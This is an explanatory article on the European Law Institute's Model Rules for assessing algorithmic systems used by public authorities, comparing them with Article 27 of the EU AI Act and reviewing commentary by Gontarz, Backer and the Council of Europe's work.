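Some people who heard about the project evidently took it for a permit scheme. In slides for an April 2022 webinar, Craig and the team answered what they called "common questions and earlier feedback", without naming the critics. They replied that impact assessment is not a licensing procedure and imposes no permit requirements on private AI, but accepted that managing risk means "some degree of bureaucracy". According to the preface to the rules, the procedure ends in a report, not a licence, and the authority remains free to decide whether to use the system.

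The reply is legally correct, since no outside body has to approve a system before use, but it does not settle the complaint about bureaucracy. An authority that skips a required assessment acts illegally, and its contracts must require suppliers to cooperate. A company that refused to provide the information would therefore find it hard to sell the authority a system that needed assessing. By June 2022, Schneider's slides for a European Commission conference made the more cautious claim that the assessment imposed no "substantial" permit requirements. The drafters tried to limit the work through a shorter version of the questionnaire, scoping and the reuse of other assessments. They gave no estimate of the staff time or cost, which an authority would need to judge whether they had succeeded.

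The supervisory authority's powers follow from the same choice. It can investigate, demand information that is otherwise secret and recommend that an authority stop using a system that has not been properly assessed. If the authority refuses, the supervisor can go to court or, where the constitution allows it, issue a binding order. It may overlook minor procedural errors that made no difference to the outcome. It cannot challenge the decision to use a system after a proper assessment, however bad the results.

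Clément (2022), in *Perspectives on frontier technologies, AI and beyond*, presented the rules as a way of moving beyond ethics charters to clear obligations. The obligations are procedural. For example, the authority must assess human control of the system, and one of the questions in Annex 4 is whether people have an alternative to the system, but the Model Rules do not grant a right to have a human make the decision. When a participant in the November webinar asked about that right, Schneider called it a key measure for reducing risk but possibly not the only one or the best.

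An implementing authority could therefore report that a system is likely to discriminate, deploy it anyway and still comply with the Model Rules. The supervisory authority could advise against deployment, and a court could stop it under discrimination law. Concealing the risk would leave the implementing authority more open to challenge, because Article 6 requires an accurate report and the supervisory authority could argue that there had been no proper assessment.

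## How outside readers and later law treated the drafters' choices

In the preface to the Model Rules, Craig and the other Reporters hoped the EU would create an EU-wide duty modelled on the rules, if a close study of the treaties showed that it could make national authorities assess their systems. Member states might then adjust the lists of systems that always or never need an assessment. Otherwise, the Reporters wanted the AI regulation to include "opening clauses", which let member states add their own rules in a field the EU regulates.

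An EU regulation is supposed to give businesses a single set of rules, and opening clauses could undo that by allowing 27 sets of national additions. The Reporters replied that assessments would not unduly burden the common market, because they do not concern the production or marketing of AI and create no substantive rules. That is mostly right, but the Model Rules oblige suppliers to hand over information, so a company selling the same program in several countries might have to answer several sets of questions.

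The EU met neither request in full. Article 27 of the AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires national authorities to assess some of their AI systems, so the EU acted as if it had the power the Reporters were unsure about. The Act has no opening clause for such assessments, although it does let member states pass stricter rules on remote biometric identification and rules that favour workers. Under its first recital, member states may not restrict the use of AI systems unless the Act explicitly authorises them to.

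It is debatable whether an assessment on ELI's model would count as a restriction. A published questionnaire probably would not, but a compulsory expert audit that delays deployment might. Member states can still require assessments of programs that fall outside the Act's definition of AI.

### Article 27 of the AI Act

Article 27 requires a "fundamental rights impact assessment" from certain deployers, the Act's term for organisations that use an AI system. The deployer must describe how it will use the system, how often and for how long, which groups the system is likely to affect, and what specific harm it could do to them. It must also describe the human oversight and what it will do if things go wrong, including how people can complain. It must send the results to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act. The table compares this duty, as adopted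 in 2024, with the Model Rules.

| | Model Rules | Article 27 and related provisions |
|---|---|---|
| Who assesses | Public authorities | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and users of AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance |
| Which systems | Any algorithmic system that a legislature lists or that screening rates as at least a substantial risk | AI on the Act's list of high-risk uses (Annex III), except critical infrastructure |
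| When | Before use, after six months, then every two years | Before first use, with updates when the information is out of date |
| Benefits | Assessed alongside risks | No duty to assess them |
| Expert audit | Required for high-risk systems | Not required |
| Public consultation | At least 30 days for high-risk systems | Not required |
| Publication | The report, without secrets | A summary in an EU database if the deployer is a public authority, but not for policing, migration or border control |

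In March 2022, Schneider told the University of Freiburg that expert review and public participation set the Model Rules apart from the proposals then before the EU. The same two features distinguish them from the final Act. The European Parliament's negotiating position of June 2023 was closer to the Model Rules. It would have required most deployers to involve representatives of the people affected and give public bodies six weeks to respond. In the final Act, such involvement appears only in a recital, as something deployers could do "where appropriate".

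The Act also covers fewer government systems than the Model Rules. The university cited the fight against tax evasion and money laundering as examples of how authorities use AI. Under another of the Act's recitals, systems for administrative proceedings by tax and customs authorities should not count as high-risk law enforcement AI. Unless such a system falls under another heading in Annex III, the tax office has no duty under Article 27 to assess it. A legislature using the Model Rules could list the system, and the tax office would have to screen any system the legislature did not list.

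Article 27 goes further than ELI's rules by covering private companies. Anyone with grounds to believe that someone has broken the Act can also complain under it, whereas ELI would require a sufficient interest. However, the Act sets no deadline for dealing with a complaint, while ELI's drafters normally allowed three months.

### The postponement to December 2027

No authority has to comply with Article 27 yet. The duty was due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed it by amending the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amendment took effect on 27 July, according to *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, a summary by the law firm White & Case.

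According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), whose author updated the timeline in October 2026, the rules for high-risk systems in Annex III now apply from 2 December 2027. Article 27 is one of those rules, so its duty is still about a year away. For older systems intended for public authorities, the 2024 text gave providers and deployers until August 2030 to comply.

The delay was partly due to a lack of technical standards. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 only one standard for the Act had appeared, on quality management. An authority can work out whom its system will affect without a technical standard, but it does need the supplier's documentation, and the supplier's duty to provide that starts on the same date as Article 27. If Article 27 alone had kept its old date, authorities would have had to assess systems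 using whatever their suppliers chose to tell them.

### Whether the Model Rules influenced the Act

There is no known evidence that the Model Rules influenced Article 27. The similarities are weak evidence of influence, because others had proposed such assessments earlier. *Judicial Review of Automated Administrative Decision-making* (Gontarz, 2023) notes that in 2019 the European Parliament called for an impact assessment before deploying an algorithm in a decision-making system, unless the algorithm clearly had no significant effect on people's lives. AlgorithmWatch, a campaign and research organisation, published an assessment tool for public authorities in 2021.

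The nearest thing to a link is *EU AI Act must have a standardised methodology for impact assessments*, which the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) published in April 2022, soon after the Model Rules came out. In it, ECNL proposed amendments to the Commission's draft and wrote in support that "leading EU legal networks" were calling for model rules on assessing AI before deployment. ECNL very probably meant ELI, although it did not name it.

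ECNL asked for more than ELI had. It wanted both providers and users of AI to carry out assessments, with a detailed version for high-risk systems and a basic one for the rest. It said it based its amendments on its own research and on proposals from a Council of Europe committee. It cited the legal networks only as further support, alongside Dutch and German examples. So even if ECNL helped to bring about Article 27, ELI's contribution through ECNL would have been small.

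### A Polish view: filling a gap in the courts' powers

Igor Gontarz, a doctoral candidate at Adam Mickiewicz University in Poland, supported the scheme in an article in the *ELTE Law Journal*. His assessment is more independent than that of Meneceur, the adviser who praised the rules in ELI's newsletter, because ELI lists Meneceur as a contributor but not Gontarz.

Gontarz started from a weakness in ordinary judicial review. A court that can examine only one decision at a time may correct that decision but leave the faulty system running. His example is a Polish scheme from 2014 that used a questionnaire and an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three profiles, using data on about 1.5 million people. The authorities kept the questions and the algorithm secret because they feared applicants would learn which answers to give. People in profile III received no attractive help, and a report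 he cites found that a disability or single motherhood was sometimes enough to put a person there. A campaign group eventually obtained the questions under freedom of information rules, and in 2018 Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled that the regulation on collecting the data was unconstitutional.

English courts can deal with such cases through what lawyers there call systemic review, in which a judge examines the rules of a whole administrative scheme and not just their effect on one person. Polish administrative courts cannot do this, because the law lets them review only a closed list of acts, which excludes government policies and most secondary legislation. Gontarz thought changing this would take a constitutional amendment. The Polish courts also work mainly from documents, which makes it hard for them to hear technical experts.

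The Model Rules offered a way around both obstacles. A person would complain to the supervisory authority, and the court would then review that authority's decision, as courts are used to doing. The expert board would already have examined the system, with access to its trade secrets. Gontarz compared this to a proposal by Lord Sales, a British judge, for courts to send code to an independent commission. Lord Sales's experts would report after someone had sued, with evidence of how the system had worked in practice, while ELI's would report before the public body used the system.

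Gontarz found the idea "convincing" but overstated what it would do for Poland. He wrote that the scheme guarantees an independent expert evaluation before a system goes into use, but it does so only for high-risk systems. For a system that poses a substantial risk, the court might have little more than the authority's own report.

The other, more serious problem is that people can complain about a poor assessment but not about an unfair system. If the Polish government had published an accurate and complete report showing that single mothers would often end up in profile III, a complaint about the assessment would probably have failed, and each woman would still have had to challenge the decision in her own case. The Model Rules would have exposed the secret criteria years earlier, a substantial benefit, but they would not have given Polish courts the power that English courts have.

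Gontarz also pointed out that Polish lawmakers would still have to choose a supervisory authority and fill in the blank annexes. ELI's drafters had offered only suggestions for both. He expected further difficulties when courts reviewed the supervisory authority's decisions, or when a public authority kept using a system unlawfully, although the rules let the supervisory authority sue in the latter case.

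### Backer's objection: who watches the assessors

Larry Catá Backer, an American law professor, was more sceptical in his March 2022 blog post *Algorithmic Law*. He argued that officials have always been able to abuse their discretion, and that algorithms let them do it on a much larger scale while appearing neutral. ELI's remedy is to involve people again by having them assess the algorithm, but they have discretion too, and Backer thought the scheme lacked a way to monitor how they used it. He also warned that assessments could add layers of analysis and so recreate the problem elsewhere.

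The drafters do not appear to have replied to Backer, but the rules partly address his point by providing for audits, publication and access to courts. His point is stronger for systems that pose only a substantial risk, because no expert board audits the assessments of those systems.

He also made a more fundamental objection, arguing that transparency, accountability and non-discrimination are contested ideas and that no adjustment to a system will settle a disagreement about what they require. The drafters knew this, and it was one reason they concentrated on procedure. They required the authority to state its view and give reasons. Others can then see what the authority decided, but the disagreement remains, and the authority gets to define the ideas first.

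Backer still called the rules "a step in the right direction" and compared them to the checks companies make on their effects on human rights.

### Presentations and the Council of Europe handbook

Schneider did much of the recorded promotion of the rules after publication. According to the European Law Institute's *AI and Public Administration* (2022), he presented them on 9 June 2022 at a conference that the European Commission's research centre and IT department organised on AI in the public sector. His presentation there does not mean that the Commission endorsed the rules.

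He then joined a Council of Europe working group on administrative law and AI. The Council's attendance list names him as ELI's representative, alongside people from AlgorithmWatch and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. *ELI Expert Participates in Council of Europe CDCJ-ADMIN-AI Working Group* (2022) reports that at the first meeting, on 3 November 2022, he argued that the law should make authorities accountable for whole systems as well as protect individuals. The Model Rules are based on the same idea, which Gontarz found missing from Polish law.

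A background study for the group, Wolswinkel's *Draft Comparative Study on Administrative Law and the Use of AI* (2022), found little law on the subject. It surveyed Council of Europe members and received 24 replies. Nine governments reported legislation on automated decisions in administrative procedures, and hardly any had rules specifically on AI. The replies came in by the end of February 2022, the month ELI published the Model Rules, so they cannot show whether anyone took up the rules.

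The group met four times, according to the Council of Europe's *Artificial Intelligence and Administrative Law*, and its main product was a new edition of a handbook on how authorities should treat individuals, the Council of Europe's *The Administration and You* (2024). The handbook is guidance and binds nobody. Its advice on impact assessment resembles ELI's in several ways:

- Authorities should test systems for discrimination before and during use.
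- It is "advisable" to carry out a comprehensive assessment of any system likely to affect the public, and to repeat it regularly.
- Authorities could list their systems in a public directory, with an up-to-date summary of the assessment if there is one.

This advice comes under the principles of equality, proportionality and transparency. The European Law Institute's *ELI Expert at the Council of Europe CDCJ-ADMIN-AI Working Group Meetings* (2023) reports that Schneider's task was to draft the commentary on four other principles: access, participation, the right to be heard, and representation. It also reports that he contributed to discussions on the rest. He may have argued for impact assessment in those discussions, but so may AlgorithmWatch, which had its own assessment tool. For each principle the handbook lists only Council of Europe instruments as sources, so ELI's absence from those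 lists doesn't show whether it influenced the advice. The shared term "algorithmic decision-making system" doesn't show this either, because the handbook's definition comes from a 2019 Council of Europe document.

The sections assigned to Schneider match his view that authorities should take advantage of the technology as well as control its risks. One suggestion is that an authority could use existing data to pay benefits to people who have never applied for them. The sections are much weaker than the Model Rules on public participation, with no minimum period for comments. Elsewhere the handbook goes further than ELI did, recommending that people be able to ask for a human to make or review a decision that significantly affects their rights or interests.

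No legislature or public authority is known to have adopted the Model Rules or cited them as the basis for a law, though an authority could have used the questionnaires internally without announcing it. The rules have been translated into Polish, but three of the nine drafters, including the chair, were Polish, so the translation is not in itself a sign of interest from the Polish government.
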